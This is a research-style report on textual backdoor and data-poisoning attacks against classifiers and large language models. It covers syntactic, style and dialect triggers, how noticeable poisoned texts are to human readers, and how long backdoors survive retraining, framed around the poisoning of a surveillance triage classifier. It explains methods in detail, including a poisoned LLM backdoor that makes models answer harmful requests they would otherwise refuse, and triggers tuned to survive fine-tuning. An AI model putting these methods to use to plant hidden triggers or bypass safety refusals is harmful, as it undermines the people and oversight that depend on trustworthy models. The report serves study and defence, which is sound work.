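*Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (Hou, Yue and colleagues, 2024) repeated the attack on large language models. With false labels and a poisoning rate of 30 per cent on film-review sentences, the subordinate-clause template succeeded 93.6 per cent of the time against Qwen2 with 72 billion parameters, 83.6 per cent against Llama 3 with 8 billion, and 82.1 per cent against Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. On offensive posts and news, it succeeded more than 96 per cent of the time against all three models.

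The largest model did best on film reviews, but it was also trained for five passes over the data, compared with four and three for the others, so the difference may have little to do with size. The results do show that a much larger model gives no protection against this kind of trigger when the poisoning is heavy.

A more recent test used far less poisoned data. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary examples and 200 poisoned ones. One trigger was a question structure opening with a word such as "how" or "why". The backdoor made the models answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse, and the researchers report high success rates before they applied their defence.

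Questions like these are common, which seems to conflict with the finding that common structures make weak triggers. Ordinary questions probably did not weaken this trigger because the model was supposed to answer them anyway. Only a refusal to answer a harmful question with the same structure would have contradicted the link between the structure and answering. The attacker also chose the answers in the poisoned examples, so this was the equivalent of a dirty-label attack.

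Iwahana and colleagues then compared how different triggers change a model's internal activations, using a scale where 1 means that two triggers shift the activations in exactly the same direction. A rare word and a sentence structure scored between 0.6 and 0.8 in the middle and later layers. A model may need more processing to recognise a structure than a word, but after that the two backdoors seem to work in similar ways. The researchers note that the similarity could partly reflect the similar answers that both triggers produced.

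### What human readers noticed

Qi and colleagues describe their trigger as nearly invisible. They mixed 40 rewritten sentences with 160 originals, asked three annotators which ones a machine had altered, and took the majority verdict. They scored the verdicts with F1, which combines the share of altered sentences that the annotators found with the share of sentences they flagged that had been altered, and has a maximum of 100. The annotators scored 86.8 when the trigger was an inserted sentence, 72.5 when it was inserted words, and only 9.9 when it was sentence structure.

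A later test with different readers gave a much less favourable result. For *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison*, Wencong You and Daniel Lowd asked seven students, all native English speakers, to pick out the sentences that seemed wrong from pages that mixed original and poisoned film-review sentences. The students missed 37.9 per cent of the sentences with the structural trigger.

The students had already spent two sessions rating poisoned texts, and half the sentences on each page were poisoned, compared with a fifth in the earlier test. Both made the poisoned sentences easier to spot. An analyst reading for content, with no reason to suspect poisoning, would probably notice fewer of them.

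The more important result came from a simpler task, in which You and Lowd showed the students 20 sentences from each type of attack and asked whether each was positive, negative or unclear. The majority verdict matched the label for 92.9 per cent of the original sentences but only 17.7 per cent of those with the structural trigger. The students also gave these paraphrases 2.1 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning, the lowest score of the ten attacks. In one example, a review that called a film a routine and harmless diversion became "If it's routine, it's not there."

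You and Lowd had set up the attack as a clean-label one. It succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time on film reviews with 5 per cent of the data poisoned, about 350 sentences. But if most of those sentences no longer fitted their labels, the classifier was in effect learning from false labels, which affect training much more strongly. You and Lowd attribute part of the attack's success to mislabelled poisoned sentences.

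Their way of choosing sentences probably made the problem worse. They ran the paraphrases through a surrogate model and kept those it was least likely to assign the target label. This favours difficult sentences, but also ones whose meaning the software had reversed or destroyed. The judges in *BITE* gave texts in a fixed sentence structure a much better score for keeping their sentiment, 0.62. Twenty sentences are too few to give an exact figure, but both studies found a serious loss of meaning.

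Someone who naturally wrote such sentences would not get this benefit by accident, because an agency's analysts would label each message by its content.

In the clean-label results given earlier from *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, the structural trigger succeeded against BERT on film-review sentences 36 per cent of the time when the poisoned texts were chosen at random and 55 per cent when a surrogate model chose them.

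Shen and colleagues found that an unpoisoned BERT model gave the target label to 25 per cent of rewritten film-review sentences. If the baseline was similar here, the trigger added only about 11 points to reach 36 per cent. The 31 per cent that *BITE* reports for a fixed structure at a 1 per cent poisoning rate would be an even smaller effect.

The case against clean-label structural triggers is strongest for film reviews, where changing one word can reverse the label. You and Lowd also report success rates of 99.3 per cent on news reports and 99.8 per cent on blog posts labelled by the writer's age group, again with 5 per cent of the data poisoned. A bad paraphrase of a report about a war is usually still recognisable as world news, so more of these labels may have stayed correct. But the students did not check these labels, and the attacks needed thousands of poisoned texts. *Backdoor Learning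 in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) still describes clean-label attacks on text as underexplored and harder than dirty-label attacks.

### Adding a second grammatical feature

Hou and colleagues tried to fix both the lost meaning and the lower success rates on film reviews. They combined the subordinate-clause template with the subjunctive mood, the verb form English uses for imagined or untrue things, as in "If I were rich". They rewrote the text with a large language model they had fine-tuned on 500 examples, instead of SCPN.

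Combining the template with the subjunctive succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time against all three models on film reviews, compared with 82 to 94 per cent for the template alone. On the other datasets, where the template already worked nearly every time, adding the subjunctive made little difference and sometimes lowered the success rate slightly. Models trained on both features still gave the target label to test sentences with only the subjunctive 87 to 89 per cent of the time on film reviews and 93 to 96 per cent on news. Such models can therefore respond to one feature alone, much as the classifiers in the previous section responded to fragments of a trigger sentence.

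The paraphrases are more fluent than the earlier ones, but the subjunctive introduces a new problem because it can reverse a sentence's meaning. One original sentence praises a film's "spirit of iconoclastic abandon", but the paraphrase begins "If only it had the spirit of iconoclastic abandon", which implies that the film lacks it. Hou and colleagues present this as a faithful paraphrase. They also did not test the rewritten sentences on unpoisoned models, so some of the success may again come from the rewriting.

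The subjunctive would change the meaning of private messages just as much. "If I were at the station, I would call you" means that the sender is somewhere else. People use such sentences to express wishes and regrets, and could hardly use them for all their everyday messages.

Nearly all of this research is on English. Hu, Yang and colleagues apply structural triggers to Chinese in *Syntactic paraphrase-based synthetic data generation for backdoor attacks against Chinese language models*, and note that backdoors in Chinese models remain largely unexplored. Results may not transfer between languages, because a structure that is rare in one can be common in another. None of the experiments described here used Arabic dialects, the material that Unit 8200 collected for its language model.

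### Could people keep up the pattern by hand?

No published experiment appears to have tested this. In every study described above, software rewrote existing texts. Hou and colleagues rejected manual conversion as impractical for the amount of text they needed.

A surveillance target would have one advantage over the software, because people who write their own messages can choose a thought that suits the structure instead of forcing an existing sentence into it. The result would probably read more naturally, and its label would be more likely to stay correct.

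Short messages leave little room for a sentence-structure trigger, though. The texts in the datasets Qi and colleagues used averaged 19 to 38 words, while many private messages are replies such as "yes" or "ten minutes". These have no subordinate clause, and adding one changes what the message says. SCPN similarly changed the meaning of the fragment "over and over again" when it turned it into "when you get back, it's over." Someone could use the structure only in longer messages, but then only those would help poison the classifier, and writing enough of them would take longer.

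The trigger might also fail when punctuation is missing or different. The template includes a comma and a full stop, which people often leave out when they type on a phone. In a transcribed call, the transcriber or the speech recognition software chooses the punctuation. A classifier does not run a parser, so it might learn the order of the clauses without the punctuation, or it might depend on the comma, and the experiments do not show which.

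The sender would also have to keep the structure out of sensitive messages until the classifier had learned the link. This is harder than avoiding a particular phrase, such as a nickname, because few people notice whether they put "when" clauses at the beginning or the end of a sentence.

A fairly simple experiment could settle the question. Researchers could ask volunteers to hold ordinary text conversations for several weeks, and ask some of them to use a chosen sentence structure whenever possible. Other people would label the messages without knowing about the structure. The researchers could then measure how many messages contained it, whether the recipients noticed, and whether a classifier trained on the conversations learned to associate the structure with the labels.

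Until someone does this, accidental patterns such as the shop orders mentioned earlier are a more realistic source of structural triggers than deliberate ones, because nobody has to concentrate to maintain them.

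## Can a style of writing act as a trigger?

Classifiers can learn to link a writing style to a label, and in one experiment fewer than 100 correctly labelled texts were enough. On that evidence, a surveillance target would have a better chance with style than with sentence structure. But language models wrote the texts in the most successful experiments, and they kept to the style more consistently than people writing to each other are likely to.

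### What counts as style

*Mind the Style of Text!* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines style as the common patterns of word choice and sentence construction that do not depend on a text's meaning. A vocabulary trigger needs particular words and a syntactic template needs one arrangement of phrases, but a style has no single part that must be present. One person might write "I shall be with you at six, God willing" and another "there by 6ish lol". A reader could still guess which of them wrote each of their next messages, even if those shared no words or grammatical pattern with the first two.

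A classifier can do the same by adding up weak clues. In the naive Bayes example, a phrase that appeared only in routine messages multiplied the odds of "routine" by 22. Suppose a formal writer has ten small habits, such as spelling every word out in full, and each is only 1.4 times as common in routine messages as in messages of interest. Together they multiply the odds by about 29, although none of them would look suspicious in a table of words and labels. The real effect would probably be smaller, because naive Bayes counts each habit as separate evidence, and people who have one formal habit tend to have the others.

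Researchers use style as a trigger because it is irrelevant to most classification tasks, but it is sometimes relevant to triage. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) uses emotional style to control large language models. An agency may want its classifier to detect anger, as one of Unit 8200's smaller models reportedly does. An angry tone would then be evidence about the message, and a backdoor that linked it to the label "routine" would have to outweigh what the classifier had learned from other angry messages.

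### Attacks with false labels

Qi and colleagues used software called STRAP to rewrite training texts in one of five styles: biblical English, Shakespeare, romantic poetry, song lyrics and tweets. They gave the rewritten texts the target label, whatever their original label. In tests on film-review sentences, hate-speech posts and news reports, the attack succeeded 90 to 98 per cent of the time against BERT and two smaller related models.

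They also trained the models to tell rewritten texts from originals, a step that a surveillance target could not carry out. It made little difference. Without it, biblical style still succeeded 92.2 per cent of the time against BERT on film reviews, compared with 94.7 per cent with it.

How easily the model could recognise the style mattered more, because a classifier can hardly link a style to a label if it can't tell that style from ordinary writing. BERT distinguished biblical rewrites from original sentences with 94.7 per cent accuracy, and biblical style was also the most successful trigger. For tweet style, the accuracy was 78.4 per cent and the attack succeeded only 72.3 per cent of the time.

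The models may have learned vocabulary as well as style. In one example, the software turned a "stunning lyrical work" into "a mighty work of the lord", which adds religious words and an old-fashioned tone.

Rewriting a sentence in a different style, like changing its structure, can mislead even an unpoisoned model. In a separate test, Qi and colleagues tried up to 50 rewrites of each film-review sentence until an unpoisoned BERT model misjudged it, and they succeeded with 91.5 per cent of the sentences. Human judges found that only about half of a sample of the successful rewrites had kept the original sentiment. The effect would be smaller in a backdoor test, which does not allow repeated attempts, but Shen and colleagues argue that it inflates the reported success of both style and structural triggers.

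*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack designed to depend less on shared words. It rewrites each sentence separately, so the poisoned texts share a style but few words or phrases. The paper reports that the attack worked on five kinds of model, three security-related tasks and three styles, and that it evaded defences that look for words tied to wrong labels.

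### Attacks with correct labels

*Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) describes LLMBkd, an attack that keeps every label correct and uses GPT-3.5 to rewrite the texts. It was tested against RoBERTa. The table shows success rates on film-review sentences with 1 per cent of the data (69 texts) poisoned.

| Trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Inserted rare letters | 6.9% |
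| Inserted sentence | 19.2% |
| Sentence structure | 26.6% |
| Biblical style, written by STRAP | 19.1% |
| Biblical style, written by GPT-3.5 | 92.0% |
| Tweet style, written by STRAP | 11.7% |
| Tweet style, written by GPT-3.5 | 26.1% |

GPT-3.5's advantage does not come from mislabelled texts. Five graduate students judged the sentiment of 100 texts of each kind. Their majority verdict matched the label for 98 of GPT-3.5's biblical texts, 78 of STRAP's and 97 of the originals. Wrong labels would therefore have helped STRAP's version more, but it still did much worse.

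GPT-3.5 kept the labels correct partly by changing the content of the texts, so a negative review could become a mildly positive one. People writing their own messages can change the content in the same way.

The test closest to triage used hate-speech posts, with "non-toxic" as the target label. With fewer than 60 poisoned posts, selected by a surrogate model, the biblical style got 99.9 per cent of toxic posts past the classifier. Some of that success was probably due to evasion rather than the backdoor. The original posts contained obvious swear words, and You and colleagues note that hiding these in a rewrite produces indirect abuse that the model has hardly learned to recognise. Plain paraphrases, with no style specified, got past the classifier 85 per cent of the time.

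Plain paraphrases were much less successful on ToxiGen, another set of posts labelled for toxicity, where they worked about half the time. An earlier GPT model had written those posts, so GPT-3.5's usual style did not stand out. On news reports, plain paraphrases succeeded 96 per cent of the time, but that figure may be too high because the original reports had capitalised headings that the paraphrases lacked. A later study removed the headings so that the classifier could not use them as a clue.

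### One attribute in place of a whole style

That later study, *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison*, presents an attack called AttrBkd, whose trigger is meant to be less noticeable to people than biblical English. The trigger is a single attribute of a register, which is the style of a particular setting or kind of text, instead of the whole register. One attribute of biblical English, for example, is old-fashioned word choice.

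Llama 3 rewrote texts to show the attribute, and every text kept a correct label. With 5 per cent of the training data poisoned, the attack on RoBERTa succeeded 99.7 per cent of the time on film-review sentences, 99.4 per cent on news reports and 99.5 per cent on blog posts. Accuracy on clean text stayed within two percentage points of the unpoisoned model's. The attack needed about 350 poisoned film-review sentences, 5,400 news reports and 3,400 blog posts.

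These figures are for attributes derived from biblical English: old-fashioned word choice for the film reviews and blog posts, and poetic language about conflict for the news reports. These results are close to the best that the attack achieved. The attack used a surrogate model trained on the clean data to select the poisoned texts, a step that a surveillance target could not arrange. The film-review rewrites still contained words such as "doth" and "wherein", so the classifier may have learned a small vocabulary instead of a tone. Across the twelve attributes that You and Lowd compared on each dataset, success ranged from 59 to 99.8 per cent on film reviews, from 42 to 99.6 per cent on news and from 89 to 99.8 per cent on blog posts.

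The seven students who looked for sentences with the structural trigger also looked for these. The table shows the share of poisoned film-review texts they missed.

| Trigger, as written by Llama 3 | Attack success rate | Poisoned texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole biblical register | 99.6% | 36.4% |
| Old-fashioned word choice only | 99.7% | 45.0% |
| Whole tweet register | 95.9% | 54.3% |
| Informal language and slang only | 97.3% | 64.3% |
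| Short, choppy sentences | 99.8% | 64.3% |
| Conversational tone | 83.3% | 76.4% |
| Plain paraphrase, no style | 10.9% | 93.6% |

Each row is based on only 20 texts, or 140 individual judgements, so small differences mean little. The sentiment labels were sound, as the students' verdict matched them for 93 per cent of both the original sentences and the texts with old-fashioned wording, and for all the texts with the other three attributes in the table.

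Plain paraphrases were nearly invisible, but they succeeded as a trigger only 10.9 per cent of the time. An unpoisoned model gets 7 per cent of ordinary film-review sentences wrong, so the paraphrases had almost no effect. This also suggests that the other triggers worked because of their style, not simply because Llama 3 had written all the texts.

The trade-off between success and invisibility is weak, though. Short, choppy sentences worked as well as biblical English, and readers missed almost two-thirds of them. The subtler versions generally got past automated defences more often than the registers they came from.

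Short, choppy sentences stand out among film reviews but not among text messages, most of which are short already. Biblical phrasing that is bizarre in a film review may be normal among religious correspondents. In 2023, You et al. had already written that a style's success depends on how different it is from the rest of the data. An agency therefore can't tell from these results which styles would work in its own traffic.

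At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, Llama 3's texts often succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, according to You and Lowd, who show the results at that rate only as charts. GPT and Mixtral models wrote subtler texts, which may require more poisoning to be highly effective. The number of messages needed therefore depends on how strongly and consistently the writer shows the style, and people are likely to differ from software in this respect.

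### What the blog posts reveal about real writers

The blog posts came from real people of different ages, and You and Lowd kept only those of 50 to 250 characters, about the length of a text message. The classifier had to assign each post to one of three age groups. Llama 3 had rewritten all the poisoned posts, so the results are not evidence about natural writing styles.

The unpoisoned classifier chose the right age group 55 per cent of the time, while guessing would have been right about a third of the time. The groups therefore did differ, in subject as well as style, but only slightly, and the model had not learned the differences well from 68,009 posts. It then learned Llama 3's old-fashioned wording almost perfectly from about 3,400. A family or a circle of friends might have a more distinctive natural style than an age group does, but a style that software imposes on every text is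 evidently much easier to learn than the loose habits of a large group.

The 99.5 per cent success rate on blog posts also needs a baseline. The target label was the age group "20s". If the unpoisoned model's mistakes were evenly spread, it would already have given that label to about 22 per cent of the posts by other age groups. The task was also easy to poison because the model was so often wrong, which may be why even the weakest attribute did well.

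None of these experiments used messages people had written to each other. Software applied the style to one text at a time, and the same software wrote both the poisoned training texts and the test texts. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) takes the same approach, using a language model to write in six styles, including poetry and legal prose.

People change their style with the recipient, the subject and their mood. Somebody who writes long, polite messages to an employer may be curt with a brother. A classifier that had learned someone's style as a trigger from relaxed family messages might not recognise it in a tense message about something serious, which is the message the agency would want to find.

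Researchers could use existing archives, such as the Enron emails, to test whether a person's natural style can act as a trigger. They could train a classifier to sort emails by subject, including a chosen author's emails on only one subject in the training data. They could then check whether the classifier wrongly assigns that subject to the author's emails on other subjects. They would have to remove names and signatures before training, since the classifier could use those instead of style.

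### Could a dialect or a shared habit become a trigger?

People who share a dialect, or who never use capital letters, write that way without effort but can't easily stop. Someone who plants a phrase can keep it out of sensitive messages until the classifier has learned it, whereas a habit appears in both harmless and sensitive messages.

The effect then depends on which messages analysts catch. If they label the sensitive ones "of interest", those messages become counterexamples. You et al. tested something similar by adding texts in the trigger style with the opposite label, four for every five poisoned texts, and retraining the model. The biblical style's success rate fell from 99.9 to 4.8 per cent on hate-speech posts, but only from 96.7 to 50.7 per cent on film reviews. If analysts instead mistake the sensitive messages for routine ones, each message strengthens the link as a false label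 would.

An accidental trigger is therefore most plausible when nearly all of a group's messages are harmless and analysts have missed the few sensitive ones. Any member of the group could then set it off by writing as usual.

*Poison with Style* describes a deliberate attack on models that write code, in which developers' own coding styles act as the trigger. A model can then produce insecure code for them without anyone adding a trigger to their requests. The attack reportedly has high success rates, which suggests that people's habits can be consistent enough to serve as triggers. But code follows stricter conventions than conversation, and the attackers fine-tuned the model themselves, so the result does not show that a model would link a person's style to a behavior by accident.

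Members of a group who all use the same AI tool to polish or translate their messages could also end up with a common style, and a classifier trained on those messages might associate that style with the group's usual label. The evidence is mixed. GPT-3.5's plain paraphrases worked as a trigger on some datasets, while Llama 3's hardly worked at all on film reviews.

An agency is more likely to encounter ordinary dialect bias, in which a dialect makes one classification more likely without determining it. In the example of the agency with 9,000 routine messages and 1,000 of interest, a dialect that appears in 900 of the routine messages and 20 of the others would multiply the odds of "routine" by 4.8, by the same arithmetic as before. If everything else about a message favoured "of interest" by 4 to 1, the classifier would file it as routine. At 10 to 1, the message would still reach an analyst.

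The bias can also make "routine" less likely, as in the earlier case of a closely watched region. If the dialect appeared in 300 of the messages of interest, it would divide the odds of "routine" by three.

A dialect acts as a trigger when it makes the classifier label messages "routine" almost regardless of their content. This differs from bias partly in degree and partly in which tests reveal it. Clean accuracy does not reveal a planted trigger, but ordinary test messages do include common dialects, so an agency can look for bias by measuring the classifier's errors separately for each one. This requires enough labelled examples. If the agency set aside a tenth of its messages for testing, it would have only about two messages of interest in the dialect from the first example.

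A more direct test would be to have speakers of the dialect write each message of interest in both the dialect and standard language. If the label changed only for borderline messages, the classifier would have an ordinary bias, but if it labelled nearly all the dialect versions "routine", the dialect would be working as a trigger. The test needs human writers for both versions, because a language model's imitation of a dialect might have a recognisable style of its own.

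A deliberate attack can build on an existing bias. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) tries to turn African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, into a trigger that biases a language model against people who speak it. Grunenwald and colleagues note that a classifier may already use dialect markers as cues before anyone tampers with it.

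A link between a dialect and the label "routine" is more likely to come from uneven data collection or careless labelling than from sabotage. An investigation that assumed sabotage would put everyone who speaks the dialect under suspicion.

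## How long does a trigger last when the classifier is retrained?

A trigger may stop working after one update or last as long as the agency keeps the poisoned messages, depending mainly on what the engineers train on next. A new model trained on an archive that still contains those messages can learn the trigger again. If the engineers instead train the existing model further on new messages, the trigger usually weakens, but the speed varies greatly between experiments.

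### Three ways to retrain

Continued fine-tuning trains the current classifier on new messages only. What the classifier learned from old messages stays in its parameters until later training changes it.

Full retraining starts with a model that has not been trained on any intercepts and trains it on every labelled message in the archive, including the old poisoned ones. Rolling-window retraining starts the same way but uses only recent messages, such as those from the last 12 months.

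Suppose an agency labels 10,000 messages a month, 9,000 of them routine. In the twelfth month, 1,200 of the routine messages carry the same trigger, which never appears in a message of interest. A group would have to send 40 such messages a day to reach that number. On Gupta and Krishna's figures, even 1,200 might be too few to create a backdoor, but this example assumes they are enough. The table shows how many poisoned messages each method would use for training from then on.

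| Month | New messages only | Last 12 months | Whole archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,200 of 10,000 (12%) | 1,200 of 120,000 (1%) | 1,200 of 120,000 (1%) |
| 13 | 0 | 1,200 of 120,000 (1%) | 1,200 of 130,000 (0.9%) |
| 23 | 0 | 1,200 of 120,000 (1%) | 1,200 of 230,000 (0.5%) |
| 24 | 0 | 0 | 1,200 of 240,000 (0.5%) |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 1,200 of 600,000 (0.2%) |

The poisoned texts' falling share of the archive gives little protection, since Souly and colleagues found that their number matters more than their share. In the naive Bayes classifier from the worked example, the trigger's likelihood ratio would be about 133 in both month 12 and month 60.

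With a rolling window, the backdoor works for up to a year and then disappears completely, because the new classifier is trained from scratch on data that no longer includes the poisoned month. The agency also loses every other example from that month, including about 1,000 messages of interest that may be hard to replace. If engineers instead save computing time by starting from last month's classifier, traces of the backdoor can pass into the new one even after the poisoned month has dropped out of the window.

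An agency could also combine the methods by updating the classifier on new messages each month and retraining it fully once a year. A backdoor might then fade over the months and return at the annual retraining, because the 1,200 messages are still in the archive. Engineers who tested for the trigger just before that retraining would get a falsely reassuring result.

### How backdoors fade in image classifiers

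Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023) made the most systematic measurements of how quickly a backdoor fades under continued fine-tuning, in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*. They define survivability as the number of model updates for which the attack success rate stays above a set threshold after poisoning stops. They set the threshold at 50 per cent and followed each model for 14 updates, so the highest possible score was 14.

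Survivability is measured in classifier updates, so a score of five means five weeks if updates are weekly and five months if they are monthly. A backdoor with a success rate of 45 per cent falls below the threshold for surviving, but it would still hide 45 of every 100 messages of interest that carried the trigger.

Li and colleagues first prove that enough clean training removes a backdoor under simplified conditions. Training tries to minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits its data. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards in every direction, like a bowl, and has a single lowest point. Poisoned examples move that lowest point, and a higher poisoning rate can move it further. When the poisoning stops, training carries the model back towards the point it would have reached on clean data. The theorem gives the number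 of steps needed to come within a distance ε of that point as:

αγ ÷ (ε × (ασ₁ + (1 − α)σ₂))

Here α is the poisoning rate, γ and σ₁ describe how sharply the loss curves on poisoned examples, and σ₂ describes how sharply it curves on clean ones. If σ₁ and σ₂ are equal, doubling the poisoning rate or halving the distance doubles the number of steps.

The theorem also assumes that the new data resembles the original data, but agencies retrain largely because their traffic has changed. A neural network's loss has many low points rather than one, and the backdoor may still work at some of them.

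Rare triggers are another problem for the bowl assumption. In logistic regression, a message changes a phrase's weight only if it contains the phrase. If nobody uses the trigger again, the loss on new messages is flat in that direction and the trigger's weight stays the same. It would shrink only if the engineers added a penalty on large weights (weight decay). A neural network uses most of its parameters for all kinds of text, so training on other messages can disturb the link even when the trigger is absent.

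Li and colleagues tested neural networks on images of handwritten digits and small colour photographs. They simulated changing data by rotating the digits four degrees further each round and by shifting the colours of the photographs. After 15 rounds without updates, accuracy had fallen from 99 to 46 per cent on the digits and from 92 to 74 per cent on the photographs, but it stayed level when the networks were updated.

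The researchers usually poisoned and falsely labelled 10 per cent of the data in either the initial training or the first update. Their triggers were a small patch, a faint pattern across the whole picture, and a slight warping of the picture. In the initial model, each trigger worked at least 99 per cent of the time. All three weakened over successive updates, although nobody was trying to remove them.

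Backdoors planted during initial training generally lasted longer than those planted during an update. Li and colleagues suggest that full training embeds the trigger more broadly in the model. More conspicuous triggers also lasted longer.

Survivability rose with the poisoning rate at first, as the theorem predicts, but beyond a certain rate it fell, eventually reaching zero for all three triggers. Li and colleagues leave the reason to future work. A surveillance target's share of an agency's data would normally be small, so the rising part of the curve probably applies.

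The models lost their backdoors faster when the data changed more. If the same holds for text, a trigger would fade sooner when slang and subjects are changing quickly.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, had the greatest practical effect. Raising it from 0.005 to 0.5 reduced survivability to zero, but accuracy after 15 updates fell to 91 per cent on the digits and 60 per cent on the photographs. A schedule that raised the rate to 0.5 and then lowered it again during each update usually removed the backdoor in one update and avoided most of the accuracy loss, keeping accuracy at 99 and 91 per cent. Training four times as long at the ordinary rate was much less effective.

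In another test, the attacker poisoned two or five updates instead of one. The backdoor then generally lasted longer after the poisoning stopped, though not for every trigger and dataset, and it still disappeared at once with the special schedule. But an attacker who kept poisoning enough of every update could keep the backdoor working indefinitely. A surveillance target who keeps writing the same way is closer to this attacker than to one who stops after a single burst.

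*The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence, based partly on fading, for owners who delegate training steps to outsiders. The defence depends on attackers not knowing when training will end, because poison in the final steps would have no time to fade. Fading likewise protects later versions of a triage classifier, but not the version that has just learned the trigger.

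A partly faded backdoor can also be harder to find. Li and colleagues ran two detection programs on the photograph classifiers, and both found all three backdoors in the initial models. After one clean update, one program found none of them and the other found only one.

All these measurements are of images and may not carry over to text. A patch or warp alters pixels that occur in every picture, while a rare phrase may be absent from later messages. The text experiments also used only one or two rounds of clean fine-tuning instead of a long series of updates.

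### Text classifiers after clean fine-tuning

In *Hidden Killer*, Qi and colleagues trained BERT on poisoned data and then fine-tuned it on clean data. The attack success rates show that almost every trigger survived.

| Trigger | Film-review sentences | Offensive posts | News reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 99.9% | 99.4% | 94.2% |
| Inserted sentence | 99.7% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Sentence structure | 91.5% | 99.0% | 99.5% |

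The structural trigger weakened noticeably only on film reviews, where it had succeeded 98.2 per cent of the time without the extra training. The real loss may be larger than measured, because the models given clean fine-tuning were first trained on data that was 30 per cent poisoned instead of 20 per cent. Qi and colleagues suspect that sentiment and grammar partly share internal features, so further training on sentiment weakens what the model learned about the structure.

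How long a trigger lasts depends heavily on the settings of the clean training. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) considers an attacker who publishes a poisoned version of BERT for others to download and fine-tune. It tests ordinary poisoning and a hardened version designed to survive fine-tuning. The next table shows success rates when the attacker knew the fine-tuning data, first with standard settings and then with a learning rate 2.5 times as high and batches a quarter of the size.

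| Task and attack | Standard settings | Higher rate, smaller batches |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, no poisoning | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| Film reviews, ordinary | 100% | 39.5% |
| Film reviews, hardened | 100% | 63.1% |
| Offensive posts, no poisoning | 7.3% | 13.9% |
| Offensive posts, ordinary | 99.2% | 56.7% |
| Offensive posts, hardened | 100% | 100% |

Most of the change on film reviews came from the learning rate. Raising it alone cut the hardened attack's success to 65 per cent, while smaller batches alone left it at 99.7 per cent. The more aggressive settings lowered an unpoisoned model's accuracy from 92.9 to 90.9 per cent. The learning rate's effect agrees with the image results, but some of the hardened backdoors barely weakened, so an agency can't rely on a high learning rate alone.

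The hardened attack worked less well on spam detection, succeeding 57.8 per cent of the time when the attacker knew the data. Ordinary poisoning worked 97 per cent of the time, but it cut the filter's score on clean email from 99 to 41 out of 100. Kurita and colleagues suggest that a trigger has difficulty overriding the strong signals in spam, such as repeated mentions of drugs and get-rich-quick schemes.

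Kurita and colleagues used short strings that almost never occur in ordinary text as triggers. They expected fine-tuning to overwrite a trigger based on a common word, because the training data would keep changing how the model represents that word. Fine-tuning hardly changes the representation of a rare word. The hardened attack exploited this by giving the trigger an internal representation averaged from words typical of the target class, which requires editing the model and so is not possible for an outsider who only writes messages.

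In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) poisoned a language model on one classification task and then trained it further on another. The tasks used film reviews, hate-speech posts, emotions in tweets and types of question. The poisoned texts kept their correct labels, as they would in triage, but the trigger was in the instruction that tells the model what to do with a text. After the second task, the trigger still worked between 74 and 100 per cent of the time. Two of the largest drops were from 99 to 79 per cent and from 88 to 74 per cent.

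An agency's own staff would write the instructions for a triage model, so a surveillance target could not plant this trigger. In the same study, triggers inside correctly labelled texts were much weaker to begin with, with average success rates of 17 to 46 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for the best kind of instruction. Xu and colleagues do not report whether these weaker triggers survive retraining.

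A trigger can also fade irregularly. Souly and colleagues taught a language model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The trigger's success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training batches. One model lost its backdoor faster than another at first but had kept more of it after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues compared only three models, so they draw no conclusion about the cause. An agency that sees a trigger weaken after one update therefore can't safely extrapolate to later updates.

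### Triggers tuned to survive

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) poisoned small language models on film reviews, so that a trigger made the models reply that they could not answer. They then put the models through two rounds of clean training. The first round used film reviews again, and the second used programming and mathematics problems along with some of the clean film reviews. The table gives success rates in per cent for three triggers: a string of rare words, one tuned for immediate success, and one tuned to survive further training.

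| Model and trigger | After poisoning | After first round | After second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters: rare words | 100 | 70 | under 30 |
| Same model: tuned for immediate success | 100 | 91 | 15 |
| Same model: tuned to survive | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters: rare words | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Same model: tuned for immediate success | 100 | 4 | 17 |
| Same model: tuned to survive | 100 | 100 | 100 |
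| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters: rare words | 87 | 4 | 2 |
| Same model: tuned for immediate success | 100 | 77 | 29 |
| Same model: tuned to survive | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In their introduction, Cui and colleagues put the loss of effectiveness for existing methods at 50 to 70 per cent over several rounds. In their results, the first two kinds of trigger lost more than 70 per cent of their initial success in every model. A further method, which edits the model's parameters directly, worked only about half to two-thirds of the time at first but then lost little or nothing in two of the three models.

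The durable trigger relies on gradient alignment. For each parameter, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased, and a training step moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. A poisoned model has two losses, one for its ordinary task and one for the backdoor. Kurita and colleagues had already shown how a small step of clean training changes the second:

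change in backdoor loss ≈ −learning rate × (backdoor gradient · clean gradient)

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two gradients and adding the results. If the sum is positive, a step that improves the model on clean text also strengthens the backdoor; if it is negative, the step weakens it. In the hardened attack by Kurita and colleagues, the attacker penalised negative sums while training the model. Cui and colleagues instead searched for trigger words whose gradient pointed in nearly the same direction as the gradient on clean text.

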